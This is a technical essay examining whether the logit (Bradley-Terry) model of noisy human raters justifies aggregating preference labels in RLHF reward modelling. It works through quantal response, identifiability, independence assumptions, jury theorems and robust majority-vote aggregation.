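# Does the logit model of noisy raters justify aggregating human preference labels in reward modelling?

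## How noisy choice is modelled and how the model enters reward training

Reward modelling uses human judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score a language model's responses. People read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers train the reward model on many of these judgements, known as preference labels, and then train the language model to write responses that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

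Raters, the people who give the labels, disagree with one another, and the same rater may choose differently on another day. Developers usually handle this by treating each label as a noisy reading of one underlying preference, the ranking or utility that the labels ought to measure. They also assume that the noise has a logit form, under which raters seldom get obvious cases wrong but often get close ones wrong. If raters err independently and have no shared bias, developers can recover the underlying preference from a large enough pool of labels. Critics question two assumptions in the logit formula, because raters may share biases and there may be no single preference for their labels to measure.

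### From a comparison to a score

Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, observes that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves, and that comparisons are especially useful where no answer is simply correct, as with a poem. A company may, for example, hire raters through a vendor and show them a conversation with two candidate replies, or show two replies to ordinary users of its product and record which one they choose.

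Hired raters work from written instructions, which the public rarely sees. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, which include pages of guidance on ranking responses as helpful, truthful and harmless. Lambert describes a typical contract, worth about half a million dollars, in which the buyer throws away much of the first batches while goals and methods settle. The preference that the labels should measure is therefore partly the rater's own and partly the buyer's, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

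The answer scale varies too. Some interfaces offer five points with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used eight points and no tie, which forces the rater to pick a side. Nearly everyone then records only which response the rater chose and which she rejected, so a strong preference and a hesitant one count the same. Meta used the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, by requiring a larger gap between the two responses' scores where raters had reported a stronger preference, but dropped this for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

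The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score it gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers turn a pair of scores into a predicted label by

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Training then searches for the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair this means reducing the loss $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is small when the chosen response already has much the higher score and large when it has the lower. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of getting scores out of paired comparisons.

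The Bradley-Terry model was originally used to rank a fixed set of competitors. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward training with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the replies of competing language models. There, 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward training, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ labels. This difference matters a good deal for aggregation, because estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ labels. Reward training can use fewer because it fits one function of a response's features instead of estimating each score separately, so a label on one pair also shifts the scores of similar responses.

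"Pooling labels" therefore usually means fitting one function to single votes on many different pairs, rather than having many raters vote on the same pair.

### Quantal response without the equilibrium

Economists explain this S-shaped curve for the chance of a choice by quantal response, a rule under which people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. ("Quantal" here means that the options are separate items, not points on a continuum.) Under such a rule, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe it as replacing the best responses of standard game theory with "better responses".

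The term is best known from game theory, where McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied existing statistical models of noisy choice to games. Their players choose noisily according to expected utility and assume that the others do too. An equilibrium is a fixed point, a set of choice frequencies that the players reproduce when they respond to it. Goeree and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. With their payoffs, a player who cooperates gets 5 points less than by defecting if the other cooperates, and 4 points less if the other defects. How often a noisy player cooperates therefore depends on how often she expects the other to cooperate, and at a fairly high level of noise the two frequencies match at roughly 15 per cent.

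A rater comparing two responses is in no such position. What makes a response good does not depend on how other raters vote, so the utility gap is a fixed number and there is nothing to solve for. Reward modelling borrows the response rule and leaves the equilibrium behind. (A scheme that paid raters for agreeing with each other would bring it back, since each rater would then have reason to guess the others' labels.)

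The simplest response rule sets the probability of choosing an option equal to that option's share of the total payoff, $\pi_1/(\pi_1+\pi_2)$. Goeree and colleagues point out that this rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and that adding the same constant to both payoffs changes the choice probabilities even though it does not change which option is better or by how much. Replacing each payoff $\pi$ with $e^{\lambda\pi}$ fixes both problems and gives the logit form.

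### Where the logit form comes from

That makes the exponential look like a convenient patch, but the same formula follows from an account of how mistakes arise. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the utilities of two responses. The rater does not perceive them exactly. She perceives $u_1+\varepsilon_1/\lambda$ and $u_2+\varepsilon_2/\lambda$, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are random errors and $\lambda$, the rationality parameter, sets how much they matter. She picks whichever looks better, so she picks the first response when

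$$\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1<\lambda(u_1-u_2).$$

Everything now depends on how the difference of the two errors behaves. Suppose each is an independent draw from the extreme-value or Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail to the right, for which the chance of a draw below $s$ is $G(s)=\exp(-e^{-s})$. Fix the first error at some value $s$. The second then has to fall below $s+t$ for the difference to be less than $t$, which happens with probability $G(s+t)$. Averaging over all values of $s$, and substituting $z=e^{-s}$ on the way, gives

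$$\Pr(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1<t)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\exp\!\big(-e^{-(s+t)}\big)\,e^{-s}\exp\!\big(-e^{-s}\big)\,ds=\int_0^{\infty}e^{-z(1+e^{-t})}\,dz=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The difference of two Gumbel errors is logistic. Putting $t=\lambda(u_1-u_2)$ yields

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(u_1-u_2)}}=\frac{e^{\lambda u_1}}{e^{\lambda u_1}+e^{\lambda u_2}},$$

and if we write $r$ for $\lambda u$ this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model that developers fit. As $\lambda$ falls to zero the rater tosses a coin; as it grows without limit she stops making mistakes.

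The model depends little on the choice of Gumbel errors. Gaussian errors lead by the same argument to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic, and Stanford's *Glossary* of preference-learning terms describes the two as practically similar for most applications. If we match their spreads, a utility gap that gives a choice probability of 0.60 under the logistic curve gives about 0.59 under the normal one. More generally, Goeree and colleagues point out that any independent and identically distributed errors produce a choice curve that never falls as the gap widens and equals one half when the gap is zero. An objection to pooling labels that targets only the logistic shape would therefore miss the more important assumption, that the errors are independent and identically distributed.

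### From Thurstone to McFadden

McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the derivation, which took about half a century. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person comparing two stimuli draws a noisy value for each and picks the larger. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce started instead from an axiom about the choices themselves, that the odds between two options should not change when further options become available. The ratio form follows from that axiom. The economists Jacob Marschak and Henry Block then proved that some distribution of errors always produces Luce's model, and Anthony Marley supplied an explicit one. McFadden showed that if the errors are independent and identically distributed, the extreme-value distribution (which he called Weibull) is the only one that gives Luce's model for choices among any number of options. For pairs alone, it is enough that the difference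 between the two errors is logistic. McFadden applied the model to travel and, as Koyejo recalls in *Human Preference Models*, used it to forecast demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it was built.

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu objected that Luce's axiom fails when some options closely resemble each other. The same problem arises with responses that share most of their text.

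Thurstone imagined one person whose valuations fluctuate. McFadden's survey notes that this is formally equivalent to drawing people at random from a population whose members have different but fixed tastes and make no mistakes. Economists liked the equivalence because it let them use a model of noisy choice while still assuming that consumers are rational. It is less welcome for preference labels, because it leaves the source of disagreement ambiguous. When six raters in ten prefer the first response, each may be erring four times in ten, or four in ten may want something else, and the formula fits both explanations equally well. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from a population of differing raters. Each response has one true utility, each rater adds a fixed deviation of her own, and the only randomness is in which rater gets the pair. They call these deviations biases,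 though the mathematics does not determine whether they are errors or tastes.

### One pair, and the problem of scale

When the utilities of two responses differ by 0.4 after multiplication by $\lambda$, a rater chooses the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 0.60, so a single label on this pair is not much better than a coin toss. The probability rises to 0.88 for a scaled gap of 2 and 0.98 for a gap of 4.

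If the reward model correctly estimates the gap at 0.4, a label for the better response gives a loss of 0.51 and a label for the worse one gives a loss of 0.91. Each label for the better response pushes the estimate up in proportion to 0.40, the probability the model gave to the opposite verdict, and each label for the worse response pushes it down in proportion to 0.60. Since 60 per cent of labels favour the better response and 40 per cent favour the worse, the pushes cancel and the estimate stays at 0.4. Had the model put the gap at 2, labels in the same proportion would have pulled the estimate down. Because developers have discarded the raters' own reports of how strongly they felt, the data reflect the size of a utility gap only through disagreement among raters.

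The split between labels, though, determines only the product of $\lambda$ and the utility gap. A gap of 0.4 with $\lambda=1$ gives a choice probability of 0.60, and so does a gap of 0.2 with $\lambda=2$, or a gap of 4 with $\lambda=0.1$. Very careful raters who see a slight difference can therefore produce the same split as very careless raters who see a large one. The data cannot identify $\lambda$ and the gap separately, and more comparisons would not help. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* describes the usual remedy, which is to set $\lambda$ to 1 and let the estimated utilities absorb it. He warns that the parameter still exists even though the data cannot identify it. Reward training implicitly sets $\lambda$ to 1 by leaving it out of the loss. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the predicted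 choice probabilities.

This does no harm for some purposes. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. But a score gap of 2 may represent quite different strengths of preference in two reward models, so Koyejo advises normalising before any comparison across datasets. It is also harmless only if the same $\lambda$ applies to all comparisons. If raters judged some kinds of pair more carefully than others, a reward model with a single scale would represent the difference in care as a difference in value.

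### Three assumptions under one word

Bierlaire, in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, states that the logit model assumes errors are independent and identically distributed across both the options and the people choosing. For preference labels, this assumption contains three claims, any one of which can fail while the other two hold.

One is about raters. Let $L_a$ and $L_b$ be the labels that raters $a$ and $b$ give to the same pair. Then

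$$\Pr(L_a,L_b\mid x,y_1,y_2)=\Pr(L_a\mid x,y_1,y_2)\,\Pr(L_b\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

Conditional independence given the pair means that once we know which two responses the raters are comparing, one rater's label tells us nothing more about another's. It fails when raters confer or work through the same batch under garbled instructions. Where it holds, each additional label adds information and the random part of the error shrinks as labels accumulate, which is central to the case for pooling. Conditioning on the pair matters because two raters' labels will agree more often than chance over a whole dataset, if only because both can tell good responses from bad. Checking the assumption requires labels from two raters on the same pair, so it can't be done with data that has only one label per pair.

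The claim about responses concerns a single rater and the two errors she makes within one comparison:

$$\Pr(\varepsilon_{a1}\le s,\ \varepsilon_{a2}\le t)=G(s)\,G(t)\quad\text{for every pair compared}.$$

The model assumes that a rater's misjudgement of the first response is unrelated to her misjudgement of the second. This is doubtful for two drafts that differ in one sentence, because a rater who overrates one will probably overrate the other. Under the assumption, the chance of a mistake depends only on the utility gap, so one $\lambda$ serves for every comparison. Results from separate comparisons can also be placed on one scale. If A leads B by a scaled gap of 0.4 and B leads C by the same, then A leads C by 0.8 and should win 69 per cent of the time.

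Sun and colleagues address how comparisons between A and B, B and C, and A and C can all follow the logit form. The error difference between A and C is the sum of the difference between A and B and the difference between B and C, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. But these two differences are not independent, because both include the error on B, which cancels when they are added. The errors on the individual responses must be independent, and it is enough to assume that they are Gumbel with a common scale.

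The last claim is about what raters like. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be any feature of a response, such as its length or how confident it sounds. Then

$$\Pr\big(\varepsilon_a(x,y)\le s\mid\phi(x,y)\big)=G(s)\quad\text{for every value of }\phi.$$

The model assumes that errors have the same distribution whether the response is long or short. If so, two responses of equal utility split the raters evenly, and any weight that the reward model puts on length reflects a real preference for length. Requiring only that errors average zero for every kind of response would not be enough, as an example from Goeree and colleagues shows. One option is worth 1 and another is worth 2. The error on the better option is always zero. The error on the worse option is $+2$ with probability $p$ and otherwise a negative number that brings its average to zero. Whenever the error is $+2$, the worse option appears to be worth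 3 and is chosen. With $p=0.9$, the chooser takes the worse option nine times in ten, although the errors on both options average zero.

Of the three claims, reward training depends most on this one, because a reward model generalises what it learns from one pair to other responses with similar features. A random slip on one pair doesn't tend to recur on the next, but a shared fondness for long answers affects every pair where the lengths differ. This can happen even when raters' labels are independent of one another given the pair.

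## The case that pooled labels recover the preference

Suppose that raters err independently of one another, that their errors on the two responses are unrelated, and that no feature of a response biases those errors. Enough pooled labels will then provably recover the underlying preference, up to an arbitrary scale and zero point. The proof is simplest for a single pair.

### A thousand labels on one pair

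Let $n$ raters compare the same two responses, let $k$ of them choose the first, and write $d$ for the gap between the two scores. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable a given gap makes the observed labels, and its slope are

$$\ell(d)=k\log\sigma(d)+(n-k)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),\qquad \ell'(d)=k-n\,\sigma(d).$$

The likelihood peaks where the fitted probability equals the observed share $k/n$, because the gradient contributions from opposing labels cancel there. The estimated gap is therefore $\hat d=\log\frac{k}{n-k}$, the log-odds of the share. If 600 of 1,000 raters choose the first response, the estimate is $\log(600/400)$, or about 0.41.

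So far this is only curve-fitting, which works whether or not the logit model is true, but the next step depends on the model. As labels accumulate, the observed share converges to the true probability of choosing the first response. If that probability is $\sigma(\lambda(u_1-u_2))$, its log-odds are $\lambda(u_1-u_2)$, so the estimate converges to the true scaled gap. Statisticians call such an estimator consistent.

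The standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $p$ is the share. For a share of 0.60 and 1,000 labels, it is 0.065, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap of roughly 0.28 to 0.53. With 100 labels it is 0.20, and the interval extends almost to zero. Wide gaps are harder to measure. At a share of 0.98, even 1,000 labels leave a standard error of 0.23, because only 20 raters dissented. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. They also prove, however, that under certain conditions comparing responses to different prompts makes labels more accurate on average, because the gaps are wider. The best pairs to compare depend on whether developers want to learn which response is better or how large the gap is.

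Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use the wisdom of the crowd to defend the use of shares. They treat each rater as a random draw from the population, so that her label is an unbiased estimate of the proportion of people who prefer the first response. They compare this to Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The analogy makes preference labels look better than they are, because the ox's weight did not depend on what anyone guessed, whereas the average label estimates only what the population would choose. Developers still need the logit model to infer a utility from that proportion.

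Counting every label equally seems to waste little. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes and used some people's answers to predict the distribution of the others'. When answers were reduced to two options, a trained method of combining them barely beat an average adjusted towards a prior expectation. On a five-point scale, the trained method needed 44 per cent fewer people to predict as well as the adjusted average.

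### Condorcet's jury

A developer who only wants to know which response is better can count votes and ignore the size of the gap. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that this works under two conditions, which Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, states as follows: voters choose independently between two options, one of which is right, and each voter picks the right one with the same probability $p$ above one half. For an odd number $n$ of voters,

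$$\Pr(\text{majority right})=\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j},$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If raters are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. With 101 raters, the share who are right varies around 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the majority errs only when the share falls two standard deviations below its average.

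Not every rater has to be competent. In a variant known as the miracle of aggregation, most voters guess and a few know the answer. If 51 of 1,001 raters know which response is better and the rest guess at random, the majority is right about 95 per cent of the time, because the guesses largely cancel out.

But voters must be competent on average, and Romaniega Sancho doubts that we can assume they are. He treats each voter's chance of being right as an independent draw from a distribution centred on one half, to represent having no evidence either way, and proves that the majority then almost surely fails to become reliable, however many people vote. The logit model avoids this problem by assumption, because $\sigma(\lambda(u_1-u_2))$ exceeds one half whenever the first response is better and $\lambda$ is positive. In a case so close that raters are right only 51 per cent of the time, a majority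 still needs about 10,500 of them to reach the same 98 per cent, although a wrong verdict there does little harm.

If developers know that some raters are better than others, they can improve on a simple majority by weighting each vote by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds that the rater is right. In Romaniega Sancho's example, two experts are each right 90 per cent of the time and three other voters 60 per cent. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking one expert. Giving each expert three times the weight of a weaker voter raises the figure to 92.7 per cent, because the weaker voters then matter only when the experts disagree.

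Condorcet's calculation multiplies the voters' probabilities together, which treats their errors as independent. A jury whose members tend to err on the same cases gains less from its size. The calculation also assumes that an objectively correct alternative exists, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the main metaphysical assumption of all such results. For preference labels, the correct alternative has to be the one that the underlying preference favours.

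### Linking responses that raters never compared

Raters never compare most pairs of responses, so developers have to estimate those gaps by adding up gaps from other comparisons, and the errors accumulate. If raters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time and B to C equally often, with 1,000 labels for each pair, the standard error of the gap between A and C is 0.09, against 0.065 for either pair alone. Another 1,000 labels comparing A and C directly would cut it to about 0.055.

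The comparisons must form a connected network. If raters compare A only with B and C only with D, adding 10 to the scores of both A and B changes no predicted label. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, no amount of data can then rank an item in one group against an item in the other. Connection alone does not guarantee finite estimates from a given set of labels. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites the exact condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957: however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. A response that wins all its comparisons violates this condition, and its estimated score grows without limit. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty for extreme scores.

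Consistency is harder to prove when the number of responses grows along with the number of labels, since there are always new scores to estimate. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove it for a broad class of comparison networks. Their bound on the error for a given pair depends partly on how well connected the whole network is and partly on the effective resistance between the two responses, a quantity from electrical circuits. If each comparison is treated as a wire, resistance is high between responses linked only by a long chain of comparisons and low between those linked by many parallel routes.

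### One label per pair

Preference datasets fall far short of these conditions. HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, has about 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses, according to Fang and colleagues. If each response had its own score, the data would form about 160,000 unconnected pairs, and the estimated gap within each pair would be infinite because one response won their only comparison.

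Reward training avoids this by fitting one scoring function to all the pairs. Suppose 1,000 different prompts each have two responses that are equal except that only one follows the user's instructions, and each pair gets one label. If following instructions adds the same amount $\theta$ to scaled utility in every pair, and 600 labels favour the response that follows them, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\theta$ is $\log(600/400)$. The estimate and its standard error are the same as for 1,000 labels on one pair with the same 600–400 split.

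In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) obtain this equivalence in a more general model, where $m$ raters label each of $n$ items and all follow the same linear rule with logistic noise. When a developer fits the logistic model to every label, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nm}$, so one label on each of 10,000 items is about as informative as ten labels on each of 1,000.

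This kind of pooling requires that what raters value in one prompt carries over to others. Suppose following instructions adds 2 to a response's reward in half of the prompts and nothing in the rest. Raters will favour the response that follows them 88 per cent of the time in the first half and 50 per cent in the second, or 69 per cent overall. A model that assigns one value to all prompts will estimate 0.80, which is wrong for both kinds of prompt, but one that can tell them apart will recover both values.

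Sun and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible neural network converges on the true reward, up to an additive constant, if that reward varies smoothly with the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a prompt and response. But convergence may be extremely slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the prediction error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $n$ is now the number of comparisons, $s$ reflects smoothness and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding. With $s=2$ and $d=1{,}000$, a million times as much data would tighten the bound by less than 3 per cent. The theorem therefore supports recovery with unlimited data. If reward models do well with 160,000 labels, it is presumably because human preferences have a much simpler structure than the theorem allows for.

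### Why noise helps

Raters' errors are useful in this argument. If 1,000 identical raters never made mistakes, all of them would choose the better response, whether it was better by 0.1 or by 10. Developers would learn the order from the first label and nothing more from the other 999. Raters who sometimes make mistakes make fewer when the gap between the responses is wider, so the rate of disagreement measures the size of the gap.

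Knowing only how outcomes rank is enough to pick the best response from a list, but not to weigh risks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action that leads with equal probability to a win or to a loss of 10. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, raters who compare outcomes without error prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so their labels cannot show which action is better.

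With logit noise added at $\lambda=0.1$, 75 per cent of labels favour a win worth 11 over the safe outcome, while 73 per cent favour the safe outcome over the loss. If the win is worth 9, the first figure drops to 71 per cent and the second stays the same. The larger gap produces the larger percentage, so a developer can now tell whether the risk is worth taking. Distinguishing 75 from 73 per cent with reasonable confidence would take around 4,000 labels on each pair. The sizes of the gaps also matter in training language models, because they affect the average score over many possible responses, which developers train the models to raise.

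A person's errors can help an observer infer her preferences, but only if the observer models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated a robot inferring a person's goals from her behaviour, and found that a systematically irrational person can reveal more than a perfectly rational one if the robot has the right model of her irrationality. When the robot instead treated her errors as ordinary noise, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess.

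### What the shape of the noise contributes

The table below helps show how much of the recovered preference comes from the labels and how much from the assumed noise. It applies the analysis in *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018), which separates the assumptions that economists usually make together, to preference labels. Each row adds an assumption to the one above.

| Assumption about the noise | What unlimited labels then establish |
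|---|---|
| Errors average zero | Not even which response in a pair is better |
| The difference between the two errors is symmetric around zero | Which response is better in each pair that raters compared |
| That difference has the same distribution for every pair | Which of two gaps is larger, and so the order of two responses that raters compared only with a third |
| The distribution is logistic | The size of each gap up to a common scale, and the expected share for new pairs of linked responses |

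Developers could test the logistic assumption by checking whether the gaps between A and B and between B and C add up to the gap between A and C. The test needs many labels on all three pairs, which a dataset with one label per pair does not provide. Moderate majorities would not distinguish the logistic curve from Thurstone's normal curve. If A beats B and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, both curves predict that A beats C about 69 per cent of the time. The curves diverge when raters nearly all agree. If A beats B and B beats C 99 per cent of the time, the logistic curve implies that C beats A about once in 10,000 comparisons, and the normal curve about once in 600,000.

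Careless raters can distort large gaps in the same way. Suppose that raters follow the logit model except that they answer one question in ten by tossing a coin. No share can then exceed 95 per cent. A developer who sees a share of 94 per cent and applies the ordinary formula will estimate a gap of 2.8, when the true scaled gap is 4.5. At a share of 60 per cent the error is small, with an estimate of 0.41 against a true figure of 0.45. The formula therefore still recovers the order, but it misstates the relative sizes of the gaps.

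Developers can rely less on the shape of the noise by using labels to estimate only which of two policies is better, not by how much. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) trains on preferences this way, assuming only that better options win more often. Developers can also record how long raters take to choose, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose, since people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference. If most raters choose the first of two responses and the minority who choose the second are comparatively slow, that minority cannot have seen a large advantage in the second. The majority then shows that the first response is better, whatever the shape of the noise.

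Cheng and colleagues also show that fitting a logistic curve can recover the relative weights raters give to different features even when the raters' noise is not logistic. The result assumes that item features follow a normal distribution, and it does not extend to the overall scale of the weights. When the curve is wrong, additional raters per item stop reducing the error in the relative weights. Training on each item's majority verdict keeps reducing that error as raters are added, but exaggerates the scale by a factor that grows roughly with $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of raters per item. Both methods recover the relative weights because every rater in the model applies the same ones. If all raters gave length some weight that the underlying preference did not, both methods would recover that too.

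## Majority voting among boundedly rational raters

In the logit model, a rater is always more likely to choose the better of two responses, because her choice depends on their true utilities. But she may not have the evidence to tell which is better. If two answers to a medical question disagree and she knows little medicine, she can only choose the one she believes, and most raters may believe the wrong one.

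Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, study how best to count votes when the voters have partial evidence and choose noisily, and the person counting does not know how good the evidence is. They call the voters experts, and describe them as boundedly rational because their choices are noisy.

### Partial evidence and noisy choice

An unknown state $\omega$ is either 1 or 0. In the paper's opening example, a stock will either rise (1) or fall (0), and each expert says "buy" or "sell". Correct advice earns 1 and wrong advice earns −1. Each expert receives a private signal about the stock and works out $p$, the probability of a rise given that signal. Buying then has an expected utility of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, and selling has the opposite. The expert says "buy" with probability

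$$\psi_\lambda(p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\lambda(2p-1)}}.$$

This is the logit form with expected utilities in place of true ones. The extra factor of 2 appears because the expected utilities of buying and selling differ by $2(2p-1)$.

The signals are independent and identically distributed given the state, which here means given whether the stock will rise.

In the example, the stock has a 25 per cent chance of rising. Every expert gets a good signal if the stock is going to rise, but only half of them do if it is going to fall. An expert with a good signal therefore puts the chance of a rise at $0.25/(0.25+0.375)=0.4$, and one with a bad signal knows that the stock will fall, so a perfectly rational expert, whose $\lambda$ is infinite, always sells. This expert is right three times in four and earns 0.50 on average.

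An expert with $\lambda=2.5$ buys 27 per cent of the time after a good signal and 0.7 per cent after a bad one. She therefore buys 27 per cent of the time when the stock will rise and about 14 per cent when it will fall. Her mistakes lower her average to 0.43, so the rational expert is the better choice for anyone who can ask only one.

A second rational expert adds nothing, because she also sells whatever signal she has seen. A second noisy expert does add something, since she buys more often when the stock is going to rise. If both noisy experts buy, the chance of a rise goes up from 25 to 56 per cent, and buying becomes the better bet. Someone who buys only when both experts do so earns

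$$0.50+2\,(0.25\times0.269^2-0.75\times0.138^2)\approx0.51,$$

slightly more than any number of rational experts could provide.

### Where to put the cut

The improvement is much larger when the number of noisy experts is larger. In a large group, the share who buy is near 27 per cent if the stock is going to rise and near 14 per cent if it is going to fall, so anyone who knows these two rates can tell which will happen by setting a cutoff between them. With 100 experts, the best rule is to buy when at least 22 of them do, and it is right 96 per cent of the time. A majority rule requires more than half the experts to buy, which almost never happens in a large group.

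| Noisy experts | Average utility of majority voting | Average utility of the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Majority voting does slightly better than 0.50 in small groups because a buying majority, such as four out of seven, sometimes occurs by chance and is good evidence of a rise. These majorities become rarer as the group grows, and the majority ends up always selling, as a single rational expert would.

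### Worst-case regret

To place the cut well, the decision-maker needs to know how often experts buy in each state, and usually she does not. Huang and colleagues therefore judge each rule by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of an ideal benchmark. Let $\hat\theta$ be the joint distribution of the state and the experts' reports. The benchmark is an "omniscient" aggregator who knows $\hat\theta$, though not the state itself, and makes the best possible use of the number of experts who say "buy". If $U$ is average utility, the regret of a rule $f$ is

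$$R(f,\hat\theta)=U(\mathrm{opt}_{\hat\theta},\hat\theta)-U(f,\hat\theta).$$

The optimal robust rule minimises the largest regret over all the distributions that could arise. We can think of this as a game in which the decision-maker announces a rule and an opponent then picks the distribution that maximises its regret.

A rule can have low regret without performing well. In the stock example, majority voting earns 0.50 with either 100 noisy experts or 100 rational ones, but its regret is 0.42 with the noisy experts and zero with the rational ones. The rational experts always sell, so even the omniscient aggregator learns nothing from them. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) makes a similar point about a rule that averages experts' reports. The rule's loss is 8/25 in one situation and 9/25 in another, but the benchmark also does worse in the second, so the larger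 loss need not mean the larger regret.

Huang and colleagues describe the chance of a rise as known, but they also let it vary when they consider the worst case. For every situation in which 25 per cent of stocks rise, the opponent can choose a mirror image in which 75 per cent rise and the experts' tendencies are reversed. A rule that buys when 22 of 100 experts recommend it would do badly in the mirror image, because far more than 22 experts recommend buying there even when the stock is going to fall.

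### When majority voting is the safest rule

Huang and colleagues prove that majority voting, with ties broken by a coin toss, is the optimal robust rule for $n$ experts whenever $\lambda$ is at most a threshold $g(n)$.

When experts are perfectly rational, a decision-maker who knows nothing about them can be wrong to side with the majority. Suppose that stocks rise and fall equally often, and that when a stock is going to rise, each of five experts has a 40 per cent chance of receiving proof of it. Experts without proof sell, so even one buyer means that the stock will rise. In the mirror-image situation, each expert has a 40 per cent chance of receiving proof when a stock is going to fall, and experts without proof buy. A decision-maker who does not know which situation she is in sees two experts buy and three sell. This split occurs for 35 per cent of rising stocks in the first situation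 and 23 per cent of falling stocks in the second, and cannot occur in any other case. If she thinks the two situations equally likely, she should therefore side with the two buyers.

Noise rules out cases this extreme. At $\lambda=1$, an expert who is certain that the stock will fall still buys 12 per cent of the time, so one or two buyers no longer prove anything.

The proof has to cover every possible set of signals, of which there are infinitely many, so Huang and colleagues first reduce the problem. An expert's report depends on her signal only through the probability $s$ that it leads her to assign to a rise. Each value of $s$ corresponds to a point in three-dimensional space,

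$$\big(s,\ \psi_\lambda(s),\ s\,\psi_\lambda(s)\big),$$

whose coordinates are the chance of a rise, the chance that she buys, and the chance of both. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the point traces a curve. An expert who may receive several different signals corresponds to a weighted average of points on this curve. By a classical theorem of Carathéodory, any such average in three dimensions can be written using at most four of the points. The authors then show that no four points on the curve lie in one plane, which lets them replace any two intermediate beliefs with a single one, plus some weight on complete certainty either way. Repeating the step leaves three signals: certainty of a fall, certainty of a rise, and one belief $p$ in between.

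At $\lambda=1$, for example, suppose one expert is equally likely to put the chance of a rise at 0.2 or at 0.6. A second expert puts it at about 0.45 on 77 per cent of occasions, is certain of a fall on 18 per cent, and is certain of a rise on 5 per cent. Their reports have exactly the same relation to the state, so nobody who sees only reports and outcomes could tell the two apart. Because experts are independent given the state, a group of experts of the first kind is also indistinguishable from an equally large group of the second kind.

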